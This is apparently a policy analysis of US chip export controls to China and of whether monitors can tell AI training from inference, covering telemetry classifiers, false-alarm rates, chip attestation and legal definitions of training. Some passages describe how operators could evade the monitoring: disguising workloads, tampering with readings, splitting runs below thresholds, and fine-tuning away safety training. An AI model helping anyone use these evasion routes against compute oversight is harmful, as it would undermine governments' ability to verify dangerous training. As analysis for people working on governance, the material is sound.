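Leicht and the opponents of sales disagree most deeply about what China would do with more inference. Leicht expects the competition to remain mostly economic, thinks a military climax is unlikely in the near future, and doubts that today's deployment is worth very much. IFP warns that frontier models are quickly becoming capable in areas critical to national security and that more H20s would help Chinese companies develop dangerous capabilities faster.

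Export limits can do little about military uses that need only a few chips. China's armed forces could run a model for planning or intelligence analysis on a tiny fraction of the H20s already in the country.

The number of chips matters more when the work can be divided among many agents, as in searching large amounts of software for security flaws or reading the messages of a whole population. The 2025 order could support 42 million agents. If one in a thousand were looking for flaws in foreign software, 42,000 would be working around the clock. A country with a tenth of the chips could run the same attacks, but it would have to choose fewer targets or take longer.

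The same chips could be used to answer customers' questions or help doctors, so limiting their number restricts those uses too. Leicht is right that such a policy is aimed partly at the economy. Hausenloy himself objects to the H20 partly because it would let China get much more economic value from existing technology. A government could still decide that the military and cyber risks justify restricting civilian uses, but it could no longer say that its controls affect only the most dangerous models.

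One possible compromise is to rent Chinese companies American chips in other countries, which the United States could cut off in an emergency. Leicht likes the idea but doubts that China would accept it, because no government wants its economy to depend on data centres that a rival can switch off at a moment's notice. The rule of November 2026 has shown that this concern was reasonable.

### The position in December 2026

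US policy now combines the two approaches. The government has cleared ByteDance and Tencent to buy up to 100,000 H200s each, but a foreign data centre needs a licence to supply Chinese companies with the computing power of 758 H200s. BIS justifies the licence requirement by citing the danger of running advanced models as well as training them, so for rented chips it has largely accepted the opponents' view of inference.

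Congress is about to add its own limit. In July 2026 it put three export-control measures into the annual defence bill. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, describes this as a new escalation in the US-China rivalry. The AI Overwatch Act covers sales of advanced chips. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require exporters to be able to check where their chips are. The Match Act covers chipmaking machines.

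Nvidia and its rival AMD lobbied the White House to remove or soften the provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was the company's best-known advocate of sales to China, resigned in November. The Star's *Jensen Huang’s departure may signal tighter US controls on AI chip exports* (2026) suggested that American policy might harden as a result. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the provisions. His was the last approval they needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Five days later the House's text of the bill included all three provisions, and AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Congress was on course to pass them within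 days.

Faisal reports that the AI Overwatch Act would prohibit sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and leave the H200 to case-by-case licensing. The Act therefore divides chips by generation. A Blackwell chip such as the B200 is better than the H200 at both training and inference, and the Act would withhold it for both uses. Chinese companies could still apply for H200s and use them for either purpose, if their own government allowed the imports.

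## Can an outsider tell whether a chip is training or running a model?

Most AI chips can both train models and run them, so enforcing a rule that restricts only training requires finding out what the chips are doing after delivery. Researchers call it workload classification when an observer does this from outside signals, such as power use, without reading the customer's code or data. In two 2026 studies, classifiers separated training from other work with 97–98% accuracy, but the tests involved at most eight chips at a time and no reinforcement learning (RL). Even a small error rate produces many false alarms when few chips are breaking the rules.

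BIS's May 2025 statement, which applies to training for Chinese customers, and the treaty proposals that would ban large training runs both depend on knowing whether chips are training a model. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* of January 2025, which the government never enforced, had a similar provision. It told cloud companies to treat it as a warning sign if they were helping a customer from outside a list of approved countries train a model whose weights the rule controlled. To follow this guidance, a company would have needed to know whether the customer was training a model and whether the run would exceed 10^26 operations.

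The November 2026 rule on rented chips mostly avoids the problem, because its threshold does not depend on how the chips are used. Only its exemption for recommender systems depends on use.

### What a provider, an inspector or a chip could observe

Cloud providers already have much of the data needed to tell training from inference, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024). Their billing records list which chips a customer rents and for how long. Providers also measure power use and traffic between servers to keep the equipment running, and some record how busy each chip's arithmetic units and memory are. They normally cannot inspect the customer's code or data.

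A provider's billing records alone can rule out a large training run on its chips. A customer that rents 1,000 H100s for 90 days can perform at most 7.7 × 10^24 operations at the chips' peak 16-bit speed, less than a tenth of the 10^26 threshold in the American laws. The provider would need to look closely only at customers with larger clusters. However, its records do not include chips that a customer rents elsewhere.

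Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run to stand out among these larger customers. It would use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of traffic between them and little traffic to the internet, whereas a chatbot service constantly exchanges text with its users. Heim and colleagues suggested that providers ask large customers to declare what they are doing, check the declarations with an automatic classifier, and investigate when the result is uncertain.

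They were optimistic partly because earlier classifiers had reached 95% accuracy. Those classifiers sorted AI jobs by the type of model, which is a different task from telling training and inference apart. The researchers had also run most of the test jobs themselves, under more uniform conditions than a commercial data centre would have.

An inspector enforcing a treaty could not rely on the provider's records, because the data centre's owner might be the one breaking the rules. The inspector could instead attach sensors that measure each chip's power draw and the traffic within and between servers. Scher and Thiergart add that the chips in a large training run often start and pause together. While Meta was training Llama 3.1 405B, these simultaneous starts and pauses made the data centre's power use jump by tens of megawatts. Scher and Thiergart consider the number format a poor clue, because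 developers have used 8-bit numbers for both training and inference.

A third possibility is for the chip to certify its own activity. This would give more direct information than a power sensor, but it requires security features that today's chips lack.

### Nine counters on nine kinds of GPU

The larger of the two studies, Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), took readings once a second from nine counters built into Nvidia chips. The counters measure how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, the power draw, the temperature, the clock speeds of the processor and the memory, and the traffic to and from the rest of the server. Reading them does not measurably slow the job, whereas a method based on a detailed profiling tool adds at least 1,200% to a job's running time.

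Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose draft treaty would need this kind of monitoring. He and Tajdari collected 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200. Of these, 867 were training runs, some involving language models with up to 70 billion parameters. Another 352 were inference runs, and the remaining 185 were other work, such as physics simulations, cryptocurrency mining and video processing.

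The classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees (400 in this case). It classified 30 seconds of readings at a time, using 166 statistics such as the average power draw and how regularly it rose and fell. To keep the test fair, Rahman and Tajdari never tested the classifier on readings from a run they had also used to build it.

The classifier correctly labelled 98.2% of the 30-second periods. It recognised 98.9% of the training periods and mistook 3.06% of the others for training. When the researchers left one GPU model out of the classifier's examples and tested it on that model, it was right more than 99% of the time, probably because it had seen the same jobs on other chips. Its accuracy was slightly lower, averaging 97.6%, on ordinary jobs of a kind missing from its examples.

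### What gives training away

A single reading of how hard a chip is working is not enough to identify training. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 other set-ups, mostly ordinary inference, on an H100 and measured their arithmetic intensity, the number of operations per byte moved. The intensity of 101 of them fell within the range for training. By this measure, prefill was almost indistinguishable from training, but decode was easy to tell apart.

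Energy use is another possible sign of training. Because of the backward pass, training on a piece of text takes about three times as much energy as just running the model on it. Rahman and Tajdari consider this the hardest trait to hide. But the counters do not measure how much text a chip is processing, and a chip doing prefill on three times as much text could use about the same energy. A classifier therefore also needs data on how the readings change over time.

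During training, a chip's power draw follows a repeating pattern. It is high during the forward and backward passes, then drops briefly during the optimizer update that ends each step, because the arithmetic units are mostly waiting for memory. It rises again when the next step begins. A chip doing inference never updates the weights, so its power draw lacks this particular dip.

Gargiulo and Kulp measured the pattern with a probe clamped around the power cables of a single H200. The probe responds to changes in the current, and they sampled its signal 10 million times a second for five seconds per recording. For each of 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, they made ten recordings of inference and ten of each of three kinds of training. They also made ten recordings of each of 25 non-AI workloads, for 930 recordings in total.

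Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier labeled each recording as training, inference or non-AI work. It was right 97% of the time on models it had not seen, whereas always guessing "training" would have been right 55% of the time. The optimizer update distinguished training most clearly. The phases of training differed most clearly in the slow part of the signal, below 200 cycles a second, so a much simpler probe might be enough. The classifier was still right about 95% of the time when they kept only one measurement in 256.

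Both studies also tested deliberate disguise, and detection fell in the hardest cases, to less than half in one of Rahman and Tajdari's tests.

### Why most alarms could be false

The share of alarms that are real depends on how many of the monitored chips are training. Suppose a country has 100,000 AI chips and 1,000 of them are training a model in violation of a treaty. At Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, checking every chip once would correctly raise an alarm for about 989 of the 1,000. It would also raise false alarms for 3.06% of the other 99,000, or about 3,000 chips, so only about a quarter of the alarms would be real.

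In the study, 97% of the alarms were real, because more than half of the runs were training. The table shows how that share changes when training is rarer.

| Chips training, out of 100,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,890 | about 2,750 | 78% |
| 1,000 | 989 | about 3,000 | 25% |
| 100 | 99 | about 3,100 | 3% |

One way to reduce false alarms is to check fewer chips. If billing records or inspections showed that 90,000 of the chips were in clusters too small for a prohibited run, inspectors would have to check only the other 10,000. If all 1,000 training chips were among those, the inspectors would get 989 true alarms and about 275 false ones, so 78% of the alarms would be real.

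Another remedy is to check again. If the classifier's mistakes were random, about 978 of the training chips would raise an alarm on both checks, compared with 93 of the others. Three checks would reduce those numbers to 967 and 3.

However, the mistakes are probably systematic. If an inference job resembles training because it processes long prompts, it will still resemble training 30 seconds later. Rahman and Tajdari's results suggest that many of the errors are of this kind, because accuracy stayed between 98.2% and 99.0% for observation periods from 15 seconds to two minutes. If the errors had been random, eight times as much data should have removed most of them.

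A second check is therefore more useful if it takes place after the chip has moved to another job, or if it uses different evidence, such as network traffic or the customer's declaration. Repeating the same measurement on the same job may produce nearly all of the 3,000 false alarms again.

Continuous monitoring also needs some way to combine the results. A day has 2,880 periods of 30 seconds, so at the same error rate the 99,000 chips would produce nearly 9 million false alarms daily. Heim and colleagues warned in 2024 that even a 5% error rate might be too high, given the consequences of wrongly reporting a customer to a regulator.

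Large training runs are easier to catch than these figures suggest, because they involve many chips at once. The classifier gives a probability, so a regulator can set a higher threshold for raising an alarm. If a higher threshold caught only half of the 1,000 chips, 500 alarms from a single cluster would still be hard to overlook. But false alarms can also occur in groups, since a company may run the same inference job on thousands of chips. An investigator would then have one large job to check, which is easier than checking thousands of separate chips.

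### From one server to a frontier cluster

Neither study tested anything close to a frontier training run. Gargiulo and Kulp used one chip. Rahman and Tajdari used up to eight in a single server, all made by Nvidia, so their results may not apply to Google's or Huawei's chips.

The optimizer update may be harder to detect in a large cluster. A single chip training a 14-billion-parameter model updates all 14 billion weights. If 256 chips share the weights of Llama 3 70B, each updates only about 270 million, roughly a fiftieth as many, so the drop in power should be much shorter.

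However, a large training run has features that training on a single chip lacks, such as the constant exchange of gradients between chips. Rahman and Tajdari detected nearly all the training that used several GPUs, and they attribute this to the pattern of communication. Their nine counters could register this communication only indirectly, because none of them measures the direct links between GPUs.

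The inference in these tests was also simpler than that of a commercial service. Rahman and Tajdari did not test a system that serves many users at once, and Gargiulo and Kulp's inference included prefill but no decode. Using only prefill made their test harder in one way, because prefill is the part of inference most like training. But memory speed limits both decode and training's optimizer update, so a chip that switches between prefill and decode may alternate between high and low power, as it would in training. Nobody has measured how often a classifier would mistake this pattern for training.

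### Reinforcement learning does not fit either label

Neither study included RL, in which most of the chips may be doing inference. Only about 1,600 to 2,100 of the 10,500 chips in Beam's RL run updated the weights. A perfect classifier would label at least 80% of the chips as running a model, so an inspector who counted only the training chips would greatly underestimate the size of the run. If the same chips alternate between training and inference, the correct label changes during each step.

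Heim and colleagues grouped RL with fine-tuning in a separate category, "enhancement". They thought classification was probably feasible for large-scale pretraining and inference, but did not say the same about enhancement.

Network records might help connect the two parts of an RL job, generating rollouts and training. Chips that generate rollouts regularly receive new weights from the chips that do the training, whereas a customer service chatbot can keep using the same weights. A provider that noticed these transfers could count both groups of chips as one job. This would be harder if the groups belonged to different providers. Neither of the 2026 studies tested this method.

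### Can the inspector trust the readings?

A GPU's built-in power readings are accurate when nobody interferes with them. Rahman and Tajdari compared them with readings from a meter at the wall socket of a desktop computer. During ordinary jobs, the power at the wall rose by 0.97 watts for each additional watt the GPU reported.

A cloud provider can generally rely on such readings because it, not its customers, controls the software that collects them. A treaty inspector has less reason to trust them if the data centre's owner controls that software. Rahman and Tajdari's accuracy figures apply only to genuine readings. Where the owner is being monitored, Rahman and Tajdari call for three protections: a secure path from the counters to the monitoring program, signatures that prove the readings are current and come from the right chip, and a check at start-up that nobody has replaced the program.

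Gargiulo and Kulp's probe does not depend on the owner's software, but the inspectors would have to install and protect it, and would probably need to be on site continuously. They would also need many probes. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that the world had a few million high-performance AI chips and that making enough sensors could take up to a couple of years.

### How feasible are the different methods?

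In a 2024 report for MIRI, Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of many ways to verify what chips are doing. "High" means that they know of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means that fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the remaining problems in a year, and "low" means that the project is very difficult technically or politically. Their time estimates cover both designing a method and introducing it.

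| Method | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring power draw | Medium | Under 1 year |
| Measuring how busy the chips are | Medium | Under 1 year |
| Comparing chips with a recorded signature of an approved job | High | Under 2 years |
| Detecting changes to the weights in memory | Medium | Under 3 years |
| Having inspectors read the code | Medium | 1–2 years |
| Adding a secure processor that monitors the chip | Medium | 2–5 years |
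| Blocking the backward pass | Low | 2–15 years |

Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of these estimates, and they assume that governments would act as urgently as the United States did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The two 2026 studies show that measuring power and chip activity works on a small scale, but they do not settle Scher and Thiergart's main concern, whether such methods would work against a state determined to cheat.

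The highest-rated method in the table requires inspectors to read the code only occasionally. They first confirm that the chips are running an approved job, such as inference on a particular model, and record the power draw and network traffic. Afterwards they only need to check that the readings still match, which is easier than recognising every possible kind of training. But the inspectors have to read the code again whenever the operator makes a major change, and a company that often updates its models may not want to let them in each time. They also have to be sure that the chips are running the code they read.

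Blocking the backward pass would prevent ordinary training directly, but this is difficult because the backward pass uses the same kinds of multiplication as the forward pass. Developers would have to use approved software and give up writing their own low-level code. Scher and Thiergart think the method may be impossible.

### Chips that certify their own work

A chip could in principle provide the evidence itself. O'Gara and colleagues describe a design in which each chip has a secret private key and a matching public key, which the inspector receives in advance. A protected part of the chip measures what the chip is doing and signs the measurements with the private key. The inspector uses the public key to check that the measurements came from that chip and that nobody has altered them.

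The simplest such certificate would state how many operations the chip had performed. A certificate that identified the job as training or inference would also require a classifier, which would have the same accuracy problems as any other. The most detailed kind would confirm facts about the model or its training data without revealing either.

Nvidia's H100 already has some of the necessary parts. Ansari describes keys built in at the factory, a check that the chip starts only with signed firmware, and counters for operations, memory access and traffic between chips. But engineers designed the counters to find faults, and they do little to stop an owner from changing the figures. The H100's secure mode also supported only jobs on a single chip, although Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would support jobs on several.

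Ansari compares three ways to build a meter that an owner could not easily manipulate. Adapting the existing counters would be the cheapest option and the least secure. A second design spreads thousands of small security circuits across the chip. Ten thousand circuits of 40,000 transistors each would add 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. The third puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof case with the AI chip. That processor would be easier to protect, but all data entering or leaving the chip would have to pass through it. Nobody has published measurements of how much this would slow the chip down.

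Ansari favours adapted counters for domestic rules, where companies are likely to cooperate, and the enclosed processor for treaties. The paper classes both metering and certification of workloads as technically plausible but without a working prototype. For meters, it cites the same estimate as for fixed sets, that enough of the new chips would be in use between about 2032 and 2034 if development began now.

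An inspector would also need certificates from every chip in a job, because an owner could report only some of them, as O'Gara and colleagues warn. And a certificate describes only what the chip did. If a chip had spent a month generating rollouts, its certificate would correctly record a month of inference, even if every rollout was used to train a new model.

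## Can a rule define training, and what can be controlled instead?

A certificate showing that a chip spent a month generating rollouts would not settle whether the chip's owner trained a model that month, because that depends on how the rule defines training. Existing definitions clearly cover a large pretraining run, but they differ on how they treat the inference used to build a model. Regulators can avoid the question by limiting how much computing power someone gets, deciding which customers may have it, exempting certain applications, or placing duties on whoever runs the finished model.

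### Two definitions and six cases

The BIS (2025) policy statement defines training as feeding a model large amounts of data while optimization algorithms evaluate the quality of its outputs and improve its performance. This definition describes an operation that chips carry out. The EU's AI Act instead uses purpose as its criterion, and counts work meant to improve a model before deployment.

The table shows how both texts apply to six activities. It does not cover BIS's further condition that the supplier must know of a weapons or military-intelligence use. A court might decide the less clear cases differently.

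| Activity | Training under BIS's definition? | Counted under the EU AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Generating rollouts for RL | Yes, as part of a complete RL job; doubtful if a separate provider does only this | Yes |
| Writing synthetic data for another model | No, because the model that writes the data does not change | Yes, towards the model that learns from it |
| Fine-tuning a customer's model | Yes, if the data amount to "large quantities" | Yes |
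| Distilling a new model from an older one's answers | Yes for training the new model, no for producing the answers | Yes for both, but probably not for the older model's own training |
| Running evaluations | No | Probably not, unless the developer uses the results to improve the model |
| Retraining a recommender | Yes | No, because the threshold applies only to general-purpose models |

If rollouts do not count as training, most of an RL run can fall outside the rule. In Beam's run, about 8,400 to 8,900 of the 10,500 chips generated rollouts, and a foreign data centre that hosted only those chips could argue that it was not training anything. BIS partly closed this gap with its clause on support by US persons, which would apply to an American engineer who maintains the rollout servers, but not to a foreign company with no American staff. If rollouts do count, the data centre has to find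 out what its customer does with the text, because the same model could write the same solutions for students, which would be ordinary inference.

The EU's approach counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, but it is unclear how to divide that compute among the models trained on the data. If Llama 3 70B generated 15 trillion tokens, as many as it was pretrained on, this would take about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the EU threshold. If five new models were then trained on that text, a regulator could add the full amount to each model's total, which would count the same compute five times. Or it could add a fifth to each, but then each model's total would depend on how many others use the data. Under BIS's definition, generating the text is inference.

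Fine-tuning Llama 3 70B on 10 million tokens of a company's documents takes 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP, or about three hours on one H100, and BIS does not say whether 10 million tokens is a large quantity of data. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pretraining, and Pistillo and Villalobos, whom Ansari cites, consider it too widespread for regulators to track. But even a small job can have serious effects. Ansari also cites research by Qi and colleagues showing that fine-tuning can disable a model's safety training.

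A developer can use distillation to train a large model above a compute threshold, keep it private, and sell a smaller model trained on its answers. California's law would still cover that developer, but the smaller model could stay below the threshold. A legislator could count the large model's training compute toward the smaller model's total, but then a start-up that trained on a few thousand answers from a frontier model would have 10^26 FLOP added to its count.

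An evaluation can be the same computation as a set of training rollouts. In both, a model might attempt 1,000 problems while a program scores the answers. The only difference is whether an optimizer later uses the results. If a rule doesn't count evaluations as training, a developer can save the best answers and train on them months later. But counting them would move a company that tests thoroughly for dangerous abilities closer to the threshold than one that hardly tests.

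Retraining a recommender fits BIS's definition of training, since an optimizer improves the system's predictions using records of billions of clicks. Counting it would restrict a business that BIS considers harmless. But if a rule exempted recommenders, an enforcer would have to decide what belongs to one, for example whether a shopping app's recommender includes the language model that the app uses to describe products and answer questions.

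A legislator could define training more broadly, for example as any computation whose output someone uses to change a model's weights. This would include rollouts, synthetic data and the answers used in distillation, and exclude tests that only measure a model's performance. But if a company stored its customers' chatbot conversations and trained on them a year later, the original inference would become training after the fact, and no inspector could have known that at the time.

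### Controls that do not need the definition

| Control | What it catches | Cost to legitimate users | What an enforcer must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on total compute | Training, rollouts and customer service alike | Large, harmless services need permission too | How many chips there are, of what kind, and which sites work together |
| Limit by customer | Everything a restricted company does | Harmless companies lose access because of who owns them, and all customers face identity checks | Who owns the customer and who really uses the chips |
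| Exemption by application | Everything outside the exempt application | Little for exempt users, but other harmless uses stay restricted | What the chips are running, for as long as they run |
| Duties on deployed services | Misuse of a service, however its model was made | Less privacy and some wrongly refused requests | Which model is running and whether its safeguards work |

The November 2026 rule on rented chips combines the first three of these controls, since it limits total TPP, applies only to companies from certain countries, and exempts recommender systems.

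A limit on total compute is simple to check at one data centre but much harder to check across many. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari describes splitting a training run to stay under such a limit as "compute structuring", named after the practice of splitting bank deposits to keep each one below a reporting limit. One RAND analysis found that a developer could in theory disguise the training of BLOOM, an open language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, as 58 jobs of 10^22 FLOP. BIS tries to prevent such splitting by counting linked data centres together. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), BIS also closed off another way around the control, which still applies to a US-origin chip after a manufacturer has built it into a foreign product, however small the chip's share of the product's value.

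A lower limit would catch more of the dangerous models, but it would also disrupt more ordinary work. Ansari cites work by Puri showing that models well below current thresholds can be dangerous, and that a limit low enough to stop them would disrupt many ordinary academic and business projects.

Chips could also enforce a limit on total compute themselves. In RAND's "offline licensing" design, a GPU falls to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. The chip does not have to distinguish training from inference, but such hardware still needs research and development.

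Limits based on the customer have been in the chip rules longest. Exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Chinese companies, even outside China, since 2023 and still do, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. Under the November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security also expects data centres to check for direct and indirect ownership or control.

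Ownership usually changes less often than a chip's workload, and a company can document it. The main weakness of a rule based on ownership is that a front company can hide its real owner, or a customer can spread its work over several providers. A limit on Chinese companies also doesn't address dangerous work by companies from other countries.

Location checks could help find diverted chips. A trusted server sends a chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within a millisecond must be less than 150 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. The method does not show who is renting the chip.

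Exempting specific applications spares legitimate users the most trouble, provided their application is on the list. But the operator then has to know what its customer is running, which a limit on total compute avoids. Translation and medical imaging may be as harmless as recommending videos, but the operator would have to recognise another kind of work for each exemption added.

Duties on deployed services apply to models regardless of how they were built, including those trained below every threshold. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari points out that much of the world has no other kind of control available, because few countries host frontier training or make advanced chips. The drawback is a loss of privacy, and Ansari compares monitoring individual requests to the surveillance of communications.

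A single duty can also mean different things at different companies. Amazon sells a configurable filter for model outputs, Anthropic applies its own policy on its servers, OpenAI offers a checking service that customers have to call separately, and Google lets customers set thresholds for four categories of harm. A law requiring "output filtering" would have to specify which of these is enough.

### How ready are the tools?

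Ansari's two papers each rate 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement. The hardware paper, from April 2026, draws on proposals published since 2022 and on research into chip security. It rates each mechanism by its most advanced documented version and uses the more cautious rating where sources disagree.

Regulators could now use mechanisms such as billing records, rough power monitoring, inspections and export controls. Customer identity checks, chip registries and location tracking by software are in the next category, "near-term". Meters and off-switches built into chips require research and development, as does proof of training, in which a developer keeps snapshots of the weights so that an inspector can repeat parts of the run. Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature.

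Most of the 20 were designed to control training, but Ansari warns that the boundary between training and inference may become unreliable as models reason for longer at inference time, fine-tuning becomes more powerful, and mixture-of-experts designs make it less clear which compute to count. Ansari still rates workload classification as usable today with cooperative cloud companies, though that rating relies on older tests that sorted AI jobs by type of model.

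*Beyond Training*, from September 2026, assesses 20 mechanisms for controlling inference. Ansari checked the published documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon to see what they already offered. A mechanism counts as "currently deployable" if a major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially, even if it would not yet satisfy a regulator. Fifteen mechanisms meet that definition, including token counts, rate limits and the power to suspend a customer. Two are near-term, two need research and one is speculative.

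A second person independently rated seven of the mechanisms, chosen at random. The two raters agreed on five and differed by one step on the other two. Ansari reports a weighted agreement score of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The unweighted score is lower, at 0.53.

Readiness was a poor guide to protection. Ansari also assessed each mechanism against different adversaries, including users who try to misuse a service and the organisations that run the model (deployers). This table shows how many of the 20 mechanisms offer adequate protection.

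| Adversary's resources | Against a user | Against a deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 | 9 |
| Medium | 6 | 2 |
| High, such as a state | 3 | 0 |

A state that runs a model on its own chips does not depend on a commercial provider's filters, records or identity checks. Seventeen mechanisms are inadequate against such a state. The other three offer partial protection: running the model in a secure part of the hardware that can certify it, cryptographically signing the actions of AI agents, and limiting the rate of requests. These counts are mostly one researcher's judgement, since the second rater checked the mechanisms' readiness but not the protection they offer. However, the decline is too steep for a few changed ratings to reverse it.

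Locally run models are another gap, because no provider can record requests or suspend accounts. Anyone who downloads Llama 3 70B, for example, can run it on two H100s. Ansari's fallback for such cases is to control the hardware, but the hardware paper finds that built-in meters and off-switches are not ready, and chips already in use would not have them. The two papers therefore offer no mature technical control over inference by a capable state with its own chips.

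### The split as a partial lever

These gaps weaken the claim that governments can stop frontier training while leaving inference unrestricted. A more modest case for regulating the two separately is that it makes frontier training more expensive for a time and gives other controls a chance to work.

The effect can be large, as it takes about 6.7 H20s to match the arithmetic speed of one H100. That handicap shrinks as algorithms improve. Ansari writes that the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls roughly threefold a year on the most demanding benchmarks. At that rate, the improvement would cancel out the 6.7-fold handicap in about 21 months. The developer could then train a model on H20s in the same number of chip-hours that an equally capable model had needed on H100s at the start.

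Competitors with better chips would benefit from the same algorithms, so the split could keep a rival behind the frontier for longer than 21 months, but it could not permanently keep any particular ability out of the rival's reach. Whether the split is worthwhile therefore depends on the policy's purpose. It could give a government a lasting lead, but it would only delay the spread of weapons-related abilities.

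The same difference affects how to update a threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it regularly, in what Ansari considers the most technically detailed defence of that threshold. Raising it makes sense if the law should cover only the largest models. But if the law is aimed at a fixed level of danger, the threshold would have to fall as algorithms improve, and a limit of 10^26 FLOP would already miss most of the Claude models released in 2026.

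Even the delay depends on other controls, because a company that can buy only H20s may rent H100s abroad, distil a competitor's model or steal its weights. Limits on renting, protection against distillation and better security each block one of those routes. A limit on training cannot restrain a dangerous model that is already in use, so duties on deployed services are needed at that point.

People who favor distinguishing training from inference can reply that the difficult legal cases are the borderline ones. A pretraining run of 10^26 FLOP is training under both BIS's definition and the EU's, and no plausible wording would leave it out. RL, the main source of mixed cases, still depends on a capable pretrained model, so a rule that covers only pretraining controls something developers need. Such a rule also leaves hospitals, translators and shops free to use AI, unlike a limit on total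 compute. This argument is strongest for developers who must pretrain their own models and weaker for those who can start from a good open-weight model, as Prime Intellect did for INTELLECT-2.

The best argument for dropping the split between training and inference is that it gives developers an incentive to move work to whichever category is less regulated. If rollouts and synthetic data count as inference, a developer can reduce its regulated total by moving work from pretraining to those activities, without using fewer chips. Ansari's related "conditional substitution principle" holds that controlling only training can work about as well as controlling only inference, but only if the activity stays mostly in the controlled stage and developers have limited ability to replace one kind of compute with the other. A limit on hardware avoids this problem because both kinds of work need chips.

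Opponents of separating training from inference still have to deal with the harmless services that a limit on both would catch. One way is for BIS to consider use when it reviews a licence application. An applicant could offer evidence that it will only run a translation service, so BIS would not have to discover this itself. However, the applicant could change its workload after getting the licence, and BIS would need inspections or monitoring to find out.
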